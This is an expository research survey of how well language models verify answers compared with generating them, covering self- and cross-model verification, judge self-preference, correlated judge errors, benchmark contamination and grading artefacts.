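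*Blind Spots* (2026), a more recent experiment with AI agents, also held the generator fixed. Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each command-line task, and several models tried to pick an attempt that had passed. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2, a much larger model, recovered 65 per cent of the difference between choosing at random and choosing perfectly, while small models recovered 41 to 45 per cent. In the terms used here, that percentage is the verification gain divided by the sum of the gain and the selection shortfall. Every verifier saw the same attempts, so the differences in recovery must come from the verifiers, though GLM-5.2 may have done better because it could solve more of the tasks.

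### Four-by-four Sudoku

Song and colleagues found that almost none of the smaller models they tested on Sudoku gained substantially from checking their own answers, even though a finished grid is easy to check. They gave the models 288 four-by-four puzzles, each with a single solution, and had them reason in writing both when solving and when judging.

Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles unaided and 25.8 per cent after filtering. Llama-3.1 70B rose from 1.7 to 7.2 per cent, and Qwen-1.5 72B from 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. But a large model did not always gain from filtering. Llama-3 70B fell from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent, and Llama-2 70B fell from 0.9 per cent to zero, which means its filter kept no correct grid.

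If the puzzles were equally hard, Qwen-2 72B's result would imply an r/f of about 3.6, compared with 1.2 on school arithmetic. The task therefore seems easier to check, but only for a model that can carry out the check. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of anyone checking a Sudoku. They proposed this explanation after the fact and did not test it. The result suggests that a task's computational complexity is an unreliable guide to a model's gap, since a rule that is simple to state still takes many small steps to apply without error.

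### Pairs within and across families

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, in areas including logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. Their main comparison used 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families, writing out its reasoning before each verdict.

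Self-verification produced the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from verifying their own answers. They accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own model family than weaker solvers did, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Post-training raised the Qwen3 models' average accuracy by 35.4 per cent and made them better at verifying other families' answers, but it also raised their false positive rate on their own answers and reduced their gain from self-verification.

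Two features of the design exaggerate the advantage of using a verifier from another model family. The first is that strong models have little room to improve, so the same verifier improves their results less. A strong model therefore appears to help other models more than itself, even if it judges all models' answers equally well.

The choice of questions also affects the comparison. The verifier's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, but a weaker model's errors include many on questions the verifier can solve. The verifier can catch those by solving the question, so its false positive rate will be lower on the weaker model's errors even without any bias. The missing control is to compare the two rates only on questions the verifier fails.

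The family labels are also imperfect. The "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 reasoning model, so some pairs counted as cross-family both derive from Qwen. That would tend to make the measured difference between families too small.

Mathematical and logical tasks gave larger gains than tasks that depended on specialist or everyday knowledge. Sudoku gave large gains, but the puzzles were nine-by-nine grids with only 12 empty cells, and the models were newer than most of those that had failed on the four-by-four version. Matrix multiplication, where checking a product more or less means computing it again, did not give large gains.

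### What similarity can show

To test whether verifiers favour answers like their own, Lu and colleagues measured how similar pairs of models were. They used a program called all-mpnet-base-v2 to turn each written solution into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For each pair of models, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two solutions to each problem and averaged it over all problems. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They compared 12 models, which form 24 ordered pairs within model families and 108 across them.

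The verifier accepted more wrong answers when it was more similar to the solver. The gain also fell as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear relationship.

This correlation doesn't establish that similarity causes the false positives. Such vectors reflect wording, length and layout as well as reasoning, and two solutions can look alike but reach different answers. By default, the program also ignores everything after the first 384 tokens, so the score for a long solution may reflect only its beginning. Similar models also tend to be similarly capable, and a strong solver's errors are hard for any verifier to catch. The 132 pairs come from only 12 models, so one unusual model affects 22 of them.

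Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different measure of similarity, the average probability that the verifier gives to each token of the solver's text. Because some text is easy for any model to predict, they subtracted each solver's average across verifiers. As similarity increased, false positives still rose and the gain across families still fell, but the gain within families now rose very slightly.

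*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) deals with capability more directly, using a similarity measure that adjusts for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the relationship remained significant for every judge after controlling for the evaluated model's accuracy. Capability alone is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but it remains unclear whether judges favor reasoning similar to their own or just make the same mistakes as the models they score.

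### Checking inside the answer

Song and colleagues found that self-checking improves with scale, while Lu and colleagues found that it is weakest for the strongest models. These results seem to conflict partly because the studies used different measures. Song and colleagues found their trend in relative gain, not in the absolute gain that Lu and colleagues report. The models also differed, since Song and colleagues used base models, while the strongest models in Lu and colleagues' study had learned to reason at length before answering.

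Lu and colleagues suggest that these reasoning models already check their work as they write. They searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96 per cent of the Qwen3 models' outputs and 73 per cent of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1 to 2 per cent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If this checking works, pass@1 already includes some of its benefit, and a separate round of verification adds less.

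The definition of verification gain treats everything before the final answer as generation, including any checking the model does of its own draft. Suppose two models both produce a correct first draft 40 per cent of the time. The first returns its draft, and a separate check then raises accuracy to 64 per cent. The second checks its draft before answering, which raises its pass@1 to 60 per cent, and a separate check then raises accuracy to 64 per cent. The reported gains are 24 and 4 percentage points, although checking raised accuracy from 40 to 64 per cent in both cases. Verification gains are therefore comparable only between models that do similar amounts of checking before they answer.

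However, phrases like "wait" are weak evidence that a model corrected anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every point where eight reasoning models reached a possible answer to a mathematics problem, and called everything after the first such answer reflection. Over 90 per cent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

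Lu and colleagues also studied two of these models, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Reflection helped only a little, which suggests that checking after the first answer used up little of the potential gain. Checks on intermediate steps may have contributed more, because they happen before the first answer and Kang and colleagues counted them as ordinary reasoning.

Another possible explanation is that the models repeat their errors. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared models' immediate answers with their answers after full reasoning and found that the reasoning often reproduced an initial mistake. A separate check by the same model could easily make the same mistake.

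An experiment could distinguish these explanations by limiting how much a model checks its work before it answers. If this internal checking already catches the errors that a separate check would catch, limiting it should lower pass@1 and increase the gain from a separate check. If the model instead repeats its errors when it verifies, limiting internal checking should make little difference to that gain.

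One way to do this is Kang and colleagues' method of cutting the reasoning off at a chosen answer and having the model write its final response from there. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of those responses gave a different answer from the chosen one. A study of the gap could measure accuracy at the first answer, after full reasoning and after a separate check, and report the tokens used at each stage. It should also give the generator as many extra tokens as the separate check uses, for longer reasoning or for more samples and a vote, so that gains from extra computation aren't attributed to the verifier.

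Commercial models often let the user set the level of thinking, so researchers can vary it independently for the generator and the verifier. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on factual questions at several thinking levels. In all the models they tested, verification became reliable with less coverage of a topic than generation required. These questions mostly test memory, so the result does not show what would happen with long mathematical solutions, where the checks are part of the reasoning.

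### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers from others. It would raise the false positive rate in self-verification, but a model can also favour its own wrong answer for other reasons, such as being unable to tell which answer is better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. They took questions on which the judge had given a worse answer than a reference model, and measured how often it preferred its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the reference, and measured how often the judge preferred that one. Because the questions are the same in both comparisons, their difficulty cannot explain any difference between the two rates.

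They repeated four earlier studies in this way, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5 per cent, 7.6 percentage points lower than it gave other models' wrong answers.

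Some self-preference remained after the control. On open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own worse answers by 22.9 points. Among Qwen2.5 models on the same requests, the effect was absent in the three smallest and was 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points in the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter models. Other language models judged which answers were worse, so part of the effect may reflect differing standards for a good answer.

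False positives reduce verification gain equally whether a judge accepts its own errors because it is uncertain or because it is biased towards its own outputs. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because hiding which model wrote the answer or using a different but equally uncertain judge helps only with bias.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) tested six open models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71 per cent of their own wrong answers in the main test. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had written it. With that increase in odds, a model that accepted half of other models' errors would accept 70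 to 90 per cent of its own.

Those two adjustments alone would not match the questions, so part of the effect could come from verifiers catching other models' errors on questions they could answer themselves. Much of the rest is probably due to models repeating their own mistakes. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79 per cent of the time.

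Jin and colleagues then made the check different from the original task. The model identified a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, and a fresh copy of the model examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer. In a first test, this rejected 23.9 per cent of the wrongly accepted answers and 12.1 per cent of the rightly accepted ones. A full version of the method had a false positive rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best method in which the model judged independently of the proposed answer. A model can therefore verify its own work better if it does something other than solve the problem again. The models were small, and false positives were more common on medical images than on general ones, so the size of the improvement may differ on other tasks.

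### Labels and current models

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove differences in writing style, they had each model choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200. All ten models then rated the choices from 1 to 7.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own choices higher average scores than other models' choices. GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. But other judges also gave some models' choices higher scores than others. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after controlling for this and for each judge's severity, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

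Labels had a much clearer effect. Chae and colleagues presented choices either as the judge's own or as another language model's, sometimes falsely. Scores averaged about 4.9 with the "own" label and 4.5 with the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the choice. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label.

Story elements have no answer key, so this experiment cannot show how many wrong answers a label would cause a verifier to accept. It does show why studies of self-verification should control for labels. If a model judges an answer in the same conversation where it wrote the answer, the conversation itself acts as a label. Presenting every answer in a new conversation, without naming an author, removes this difference between self-verification and verification by another model.

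### How independent another model is

Using a verifier from another developer does not guarantee different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten language model judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges as

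n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Because the judges' verdicts are correlated, ten judges provide only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. In up to 28 per cent of comparisons between two systems, treating the judges as independent made a difference look statistically significant when it was not.

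A developer choosing a verifier can therefore face a tradeoff between accuracy and independence. A more accurate model answers more questions correctly, but its remaining errors may overlap more with those of an equally strong generator. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to estimate each judge's accuracy and the judges' shared mistakes. For a generator and a verifier, a developer can use the same examples to estimate the verifier's solve rate and its false positive rate on the generator's errors.

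## Contamination and memorised answers

A verifier's solve rate on a benchmark is weak evidence of its ability if it was trained on the answers. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because developers train models on text from the web, where many test questions appear alongside full solutions. Contamination inflates a generator's measured ability to produce answers and a verifier's measured ability to check them, so it can widen or narrow the measured gap.

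### Who has memorised the answers

In the worked example, pass@1 is 0.40 and accuracy after filtering is 0.64. Suppose 30 per cent of the questions have leaked. A generator that has memorised a question always answers it correctly, and a verifier that has memorised it accepts only correct answers.

If both the generator and the verifier have memorised the leaked questions, pass@1 is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58 and filtered accuracy is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.64 = 0.75, so the gain falls from 24 points to 17. If only a separate verifier has memorised them, filtered accuracy is again 0.75 but pass@1 stays at 0.40, so the gain rises to 35 points. The table also gives the other main measures.

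| Who has memorised 30% of the questions | pass@1 | Filtered accuracy | Gain | Selection shortfall, eight samples | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.35 | +0.35 |
| Generator and verifier | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.24 | +0.25 |
| Generator only | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.24 | +0.17 |
| Verifier only | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.24 | +0.43 |

Once the generator has memorised a question, every sample is correct, so the gain is the same whether or not the verifier has memorised it too. The shortfall shrinks by the same amount in all three contaminated cases, so contamination always makes the system look better at selecting answers.

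Partial memorisation can instead increase the gain. The verifier in the example adds 7 points on a question the generator would normally solve 5 per cent of the time, but 24 points if some exposure to the question raises that rate to 40 per cent.

### Evidence from widely used benchmarks

One way to look for contamination is to give a model the first part of a test question and see whether it can write the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with several sets of mathematics problems. The next table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60 per cent of the text. AMC is an easier competition than AIME, and LiveMathBench was a new set of problems at the time.

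| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for the Llama model. The drop to zero on newer problems is strong evidence that the older ones were in the Qwen models' training data.

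The completion test can give false alarms when the end of a question is easy to guess. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this happens on 60 problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. None of the seven models tested could have seen the 2026 problems. When given 40 or 60 per cent of the text, no model completed any of the 60 problems exactly. When given 80 per cent, the models did so 8.6 per cent of the time, often because only a short request such as "Find m+n" was missing. The results in the table used 60 per cent, so false alarms of this kind should not affect them much.

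The test can also miss contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 questions, but DeepSeek's retrained version, one of the models in Anand's study, completed only 2.6 per cent. Further training may have removed the ability to recite the questions without removing the benefit of having seen them. Anand therefore treats a clean result as weak evidence that a model has not seen the questions.

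Older AIME problems are a poor choice for testing almost any current model. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) removed AIME problems that overlapped with its training and validation data, mainly the public training set DAPO. Only 6 of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023 remained. All 30 from 2024 passed this filter, but Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, found strong signs that most leading models had seen those too.

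There is similar evidence for GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark that Cobbe and colleagues created. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that Qwen-1.8B, an early model in the Qwen family, could reproduce every tested five-word sequence in 223 GSM8K questions. These questions may have come from GSM8K's public training set rather than its test set. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found statistical signs of memorisation in both GSM8K and MATH, the larger set that MATH-500 comes from. Depending on the model, it found them for 21 to 78 per cent of the GSM8K questions tested and 26 to 71 per cent of the MATH questions tested.

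Estimates of contamination depend heavily on the method. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested 513 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. A search for matching text flagged 13.8 per cent of them. When they hid an answer option or a word and asked models to fill it in, 72.5 per cent of the questions produced signs of memorisation.

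Lu and colleagues compared 37 models using GSM8K, AIME and MMLU. They found that when a model verified another model's answers, the gain was generally larger on tasks that were easier to solve. AIME was an outlier, with one of the larger gains. They suggest that some models may have seen similar problems during post-training, but they did not test this. Contamination could explain the larger gain if verifiers had memorised problems that the solvers had not, or if solvers had memorised them only partly.

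Contamination might also exaggerate Lu and colleagues' main result, that verification helps more across model families than within them. If Qwen models have memorised more test questions than Llama models, a Qwen model checking its own answers resembles the case in the second row of the first table, and one checking a Llama model's answers resembles the case in the last row. Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because self-verification added little on any task, including puzzles that the researchers generated themselves.

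### New, altered and generated questions

The most direct remedy is to test models on questions written after their training. Balunovic and colleagues run models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, and their paper covers 162 problems from seven competitions. But a question set that is new to one model may not be new to a later one. *Seirênes* (2026) notes that AIME 2025 appeared after the release of Qwen2.5 but before that of the Qwen3 models it tested. In a study of the gap, the questions must be newer than both the generator and the verifier. New questions may also resemble old ones. Balunovic and colleagues found that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest.

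Lower accuracy on new questions does not prove that a model had memorised the old ones, because the new questions may be harder. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one model scored 58.5 per cent on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7 per cent on those from 2025. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the model finishing its reasoning less often, on 37 per cent of the new problems compared with 62 per cent of the old ones. When it finished, it answered all of the new problems and 90 per cent of the old ones correctly. This is consistent with the new problems being harder, but memorisation could also have helped the model finish the old ones, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from contamination.

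Altering old questions makes it easier to keep their difficulty constant. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* changed the meaning of the arithmetic operators in GSM8K questions, and the solutions to match, but kept the wording and numbers. The signs of memorisation disappeared in all the models. A smaller change may leave the answer exposed. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) rewrote GSM8K questions without changing the numbers or answers, and used these paraphrases as a separate form of contamination. Balunovic and colleagues note that the method of solution may stay the same even when the answer changes. Redefining an operator may also make solving and checking harder by different amounts, which would change the gap even without contamination.

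Wu and colleagues built a program that can generate an almost unlimited supply of new arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They used it to examine the surprising finding that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random during training raised its accuracy on MATH-500. Only correct rewards steadily improved accuracy on the generated expressions, and they concluded that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers. Contamination is a likely explanation but not the only possible one, because the two sets of problems also differ in format and in how the rewards worked. The result is a reason for caution about studies that train Qwen models on their own judgements or majority votes and then test them on old benchmarks.

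Long arithmetic expressions would be a poor test of the gap, since they are about as hard to check as to solve. The logic puzzles and Sudoku grids that Lu and colleagues generated are better tests, but not every generated puzzle is new. There are only 288 completed four-by-four Sudoku grids, so a model could have seen every possible solution to the small puzzles that Song and colleagues used. Results on puzzles may also be weak evidence about other kinds of work.

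Language models can write new questions on a wider range of subjects. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess a hidden wrong option in multiple-choice questions. The models guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, although, according to the paper, patterns in some of the new questions may still have helped them.

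Researchers can also leak questions on purpose. In one experiment, *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* trained models on 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and kept the other 659 for comparison. The same design could test the arithmetic above directly by leaking half of a benchmark to the generator, the verifier or both and measuring the gain on each half.

### Learning invented facts

Inventing the facts gives researchers still more control, because no model can have seen them before the experiment. Davidson and colleagues invented 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and used them to train a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). The models had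 between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

After each pass through the training sentences, which contained no questions, the researchers tested whether the models could supply the missing fact, accept a correct answer and reject a wrong one. They asked each verification question in two ways, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model could not do well by always agreeing. They also asked about real diseases and drugs, to check that the models had not started naming Hoibalbali as the cure for every disease.

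In all eight models, verification improved before generation. The gap then shrank as both approached their maximum, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. Guessing explains part of verification's early lead, but it does not explain the stage when models verified facts well above chance and could hardly produce them. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the training sentences, did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

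This finding suggests that a completion test may miss some contamination, because it detects only text that a model can reproduce, and a model may recognise a leaked answer before it can produce it. Light contamination could therefore increase a model's accuracy difference without being detected, and heavier contamination could shrink the difference again.

Davidson and colleagues also continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Accuracy at producing the invented facts collapsed, while accuracy at verifying them fell more gradually and levelled off higher. Verification accuracy stayed highest in the larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

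In a third experiment, the researchers changed the answers in the training sentences and continued training. The models then produced the new answers and almost never gave the old ones, but when asked to verify, they accepted both. No training sentence had said that the old answer was wrong, as is also common when real facts change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake in the music-chart test described earlier, when they accepted songs from neighbouring weeks.

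These experiments are the best evidence so far on how exposure affects the two abilities, because the researchers controlled it. But they trained the models on the facts after main training had finished, using short sentences that each stated a fact outright. The abilities may appear in a different order for facts mentioned in passing among trillions of words of training text.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

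Davidson and colleagues could not control the training data of commercial models, so they chose real facts that probably appear in that data at different rates. They asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. The wrong proposals were close to the truth. Index values were off by up to 2 per cent, basketball scores were off by up to ten points, and in the lottery draws two of the five main numbers were wrong.

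The results followed the same order as the controlled experiment. For older and less widely reported events, models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage they could verify it but often not produce it, and with the most coverage they could do both. The index reached this last stage earliest, and the lottery never fully reached it. The three subjects are not entirely comparable, since a lottery draw has six numbers to get right and an index value is a single number, but this does not affect the trend over time within each subject.

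The table gives averages over the three subjects, in per cent, at a low thinking level.

| Model | Correct answers produced | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 |

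Within each family, the accuracy difference is largest for the smallest model. It is 39 points for GPT-5.4 nano and 28 for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 nano gets only 39 per cent of its verdicts right, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy difference is large because it produced no correct answers, often declining to answer, but never declined to give a verdict.

More thinking barely changed how many correct answers the models produced. With more thinking, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 91 per cent of correct proposals, up from 71 per cent, but rejected only 43 per cent of wrong ones, down from 54 per cent. The extra reasoning made this model more likely to accept proposals, right or wrong, and only slightly more accurate.

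### The missing gain on Natural Questions

Song and colleagues had earlier found almost no gap for factual questions. They used 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The four Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5 and 41 per cent correctly. Keeping only the 20 per cent of answers that each model rated most likely to be correct changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.8 points. The same filter added 2.4 to 5.3 points on school arithmetic. Across all 14 models and two ways of filtering, the change in accuracy on Natural Questions ranged from −2.3 to +0.8 points.

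Song and colleagues had expected this. They argued that a model can answer a factual question only if it has learned the fact, and that if it hasn't, checking adds little. Davidson and colleagues argue instead that the gap for a fact exists only at intermediate levels of exposure to it. They argue that models had probably seen the facts in Natural Questions more than that, so they could produce them as well as they could verify them.

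That explanation fits poorly with the accuracy figures, because a model that answers 6.5 per cent of questions correctly has not learned most of the facts thoroughly. Accuracy also rose steadily with model size, so each model had probably learned at least some facts only partly. This counts against a more plausible version of the explanation, in which each model had learned some facts thoroughly and others not at all, with few in between.

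The two studies also measure different things, which may explain more of the disagreement. Song and colleagues measured verification gain, while Davidson and colleagues measured the accuracy difference. Suppose a model always produces and recognises 40 per cent of facts, recognises another 30 per cent that it never produces, and only guesses when asked to verify the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.85 and its generation accuracy is 0.40, so the accuracy difference is +0.45. Its verification gain is zero, because its samples for each question are either all correct or all wrong, and filtering them changes nothing.

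The wrong answers also came from different sources. For Natural Questions, the model had generated them itself and so had already treated them as plausible, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers to the model. Natural Questions also counts an answer as correct only if it is on a list, so a verifier may be marked wrong for accepting a correct answer that the list omits.

Davidson and colleagues did not test whether their models could improve by choosing among several samples. Testing this at each stage of training on the invented facts would help settle whether intermediate exposure is what matters. If it is, the verification gain should rise from zero and then fall as the models master the facts. If the gain stays near zero throughout while the accuracy difference rises and falls, the models' ability to recognise facts helps users who propose answers but does not help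 the models improve their own.

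## Answer format and grading

A grading program has to find the final answer in an output before it can compare it with the answer key, so a right answer in the wrong format can count as wrong. Suppose half of a generator's answers are right, but the program cannot read 20 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Graded pass@1 is then 0.40. A filter that removes only the unreadable outputs raises it to 0.50 without checking whether any answer is right. This filter is still a useful verifier by the usual measures, since it has a verification gain of 0.10, accepts every answer graded correct and rejects a third of those graded wrong.

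Much rarer formatting problems could produce gains as large as some published ones. In the school arithmetic experiment by Song and colleagues, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 72B from 74.6 to 77.1 per cent. If the grader couldn't read about 3 per cent of the outputs, removing those alone would have had the same effect. Each prompt included four worked examples, which probably kept such failures rare. A study can rule out this explanation by also running a filter that checks only the format, and counting only the verifier's gain beyond that filter's.

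Song and colleagues saw format inflate a different measure, the improvement in accuracy from before to after training. They trained models on the models' own filtered answers and expected each trained model to be at most about as accurate as those answers. Some did better because their outputs now matched the format the benchmark required. Suppose filtering removes half of the unreadable outputs in the example, raising graded accuracy from 0.40 to 0.44, and the trained model then always uses the right format and scores 0.50. Training has improved graded accuracy by 10 points, while the gap is about 4 points, and the answers themselves are no better. This is one reason Song and colleagues prefer the gap to a before-and-after comparison, although the gap in this example also comes entirely from format.

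### Missing verdicts

Verifiers can produce unreadable outputs too, and studies treat these differently. Lu and colleagues told both solvers and verifiers to put their conclusion in a box, and discarded any output without one. Zhou and colleagues count an unreadable verdict as half an acceptance. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, count a missing verdict as wrong. A working system would probably treat an unreadable verdict as a rejection and try another answer.

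The table applies these conventions to the verifier from the worked example, assuming it fails to give a verdict 20 per cent of the time. The verifier accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Pass@1 is 0.40.

| Missing verdicts | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
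| Half an acceptance | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Wrong verdict | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Rejection | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Discarding and rejecting give the same gain, but the system that rejects needs more samples, because it accepts 40 per cent of answers instead of 50.

Whether missing verdicts counted as errors made a large difference in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who had AI agents write verifier programs for other agents' tasks. They measured agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, verifiers written by an agent called pi had the highest kappa of any system, 0.67, on the attempts they judged. But they gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 attempts, and counting those as errors lowered kappa to 0.05.

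Discarding a generator's unreadable outputs can also hide its failures on hard questions. Suppose a generator finishes every answer on the easy half of a test and gets 70 per cent of them right. On the hard half, it finishes only half of its answers and gets a fifth of those right. Its pass@1 is 0.40 if unfinished answers count as wrong, and 0.53 if the experimenter discards them and pools the rest. The second figure leaves less room for a verifier to improve the score, and it overstates how often a user would get a right answer.

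### Length limits

Answers are often unreadable because the generator reached its length limit. Song and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per output, and Lu and colleagues allowed 8,192. A solution that stops halfway usually has no final answer, so it counts as wrong, and a verifier can reject it simply because it stops mid-sentence.

This can make a simple check look powerful. One model described earlier finished its reasoning on 37 per cent of AIME 2025 problems and was right whenever it finished. A filter that kept only finished answers would have raised accuracy from 37 per cent overall to 100 per cent on the answers it kept. It would have had no answer to return for the other problems, so a higher limit might have helped more than any verifier.

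Lu and colleagues remove cut-off answers before verification, so their verifiers' scores don't benefit from rejecting them. Song and colleagues don't describe such a step. Their limit on answer length was probably generous for school arithmetic and tighter for competition mathematics, where solutions are longer. Reporting the gain on finished answers separately would show how much of the total gain came from the limit.

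### Multiple choice

A multiple-choice question gives the generator the right answer along with some wrong ones, so answering it is partly a matter of recognition. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of models' intuition about training neural networks, measures how much the number of options matters. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) presents the same material with two, three, five and ten options, and fits the results with a formula in which a model knows a share a of the answers and guesses the rest:

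accuracy with k options = a + (1 − a) / k

A model that knows 40 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest at random would score 0.46 on average with ten options, 0.55 with four and 0.70 with two. If it scored 0.40 on free answers and 0.70 on balanced true-or-false questions, the accuracy difference would be +0.30, even though it knew the same facts in both tests.

The formula fitted all four models well, with an R² of at least 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. That figure overstates how well the formula works, because the fit includes the trivial case of a single option, where the formula gives 1 for any model. The formula also leaves out partial knowledge. For example, a model that can rule out two of four options will be right half the time by guessing between the other two.

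A model can sometimes work out the answer from the options alone. Someone who sees only "Paris", "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Nice" might guess that the question asks for the capital of France and choose Paris. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that reasoning models were surprisingly accurate when they saw only the options. On school and college questions, they did much better when they also saw the question. But on graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini and two other models, answering without extended reasoning, scored about the same either way. Reasoning improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 cases, so it does not reliably help models guess this way.

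A model that infers the missing question and answers it is using knowledge, unlike one that has learned to pick the longest option. *BenchMarker* (2026) helps distinguish the two by asking the model to guess the question as well as the answer. It then uses a second prompt to check whether the guess matches the original question, or is close enough that someone who could answer one could probably answer the other. Whether the model infers the question or picks the longest option, having the options makes the task easier than producing an answer unaided.

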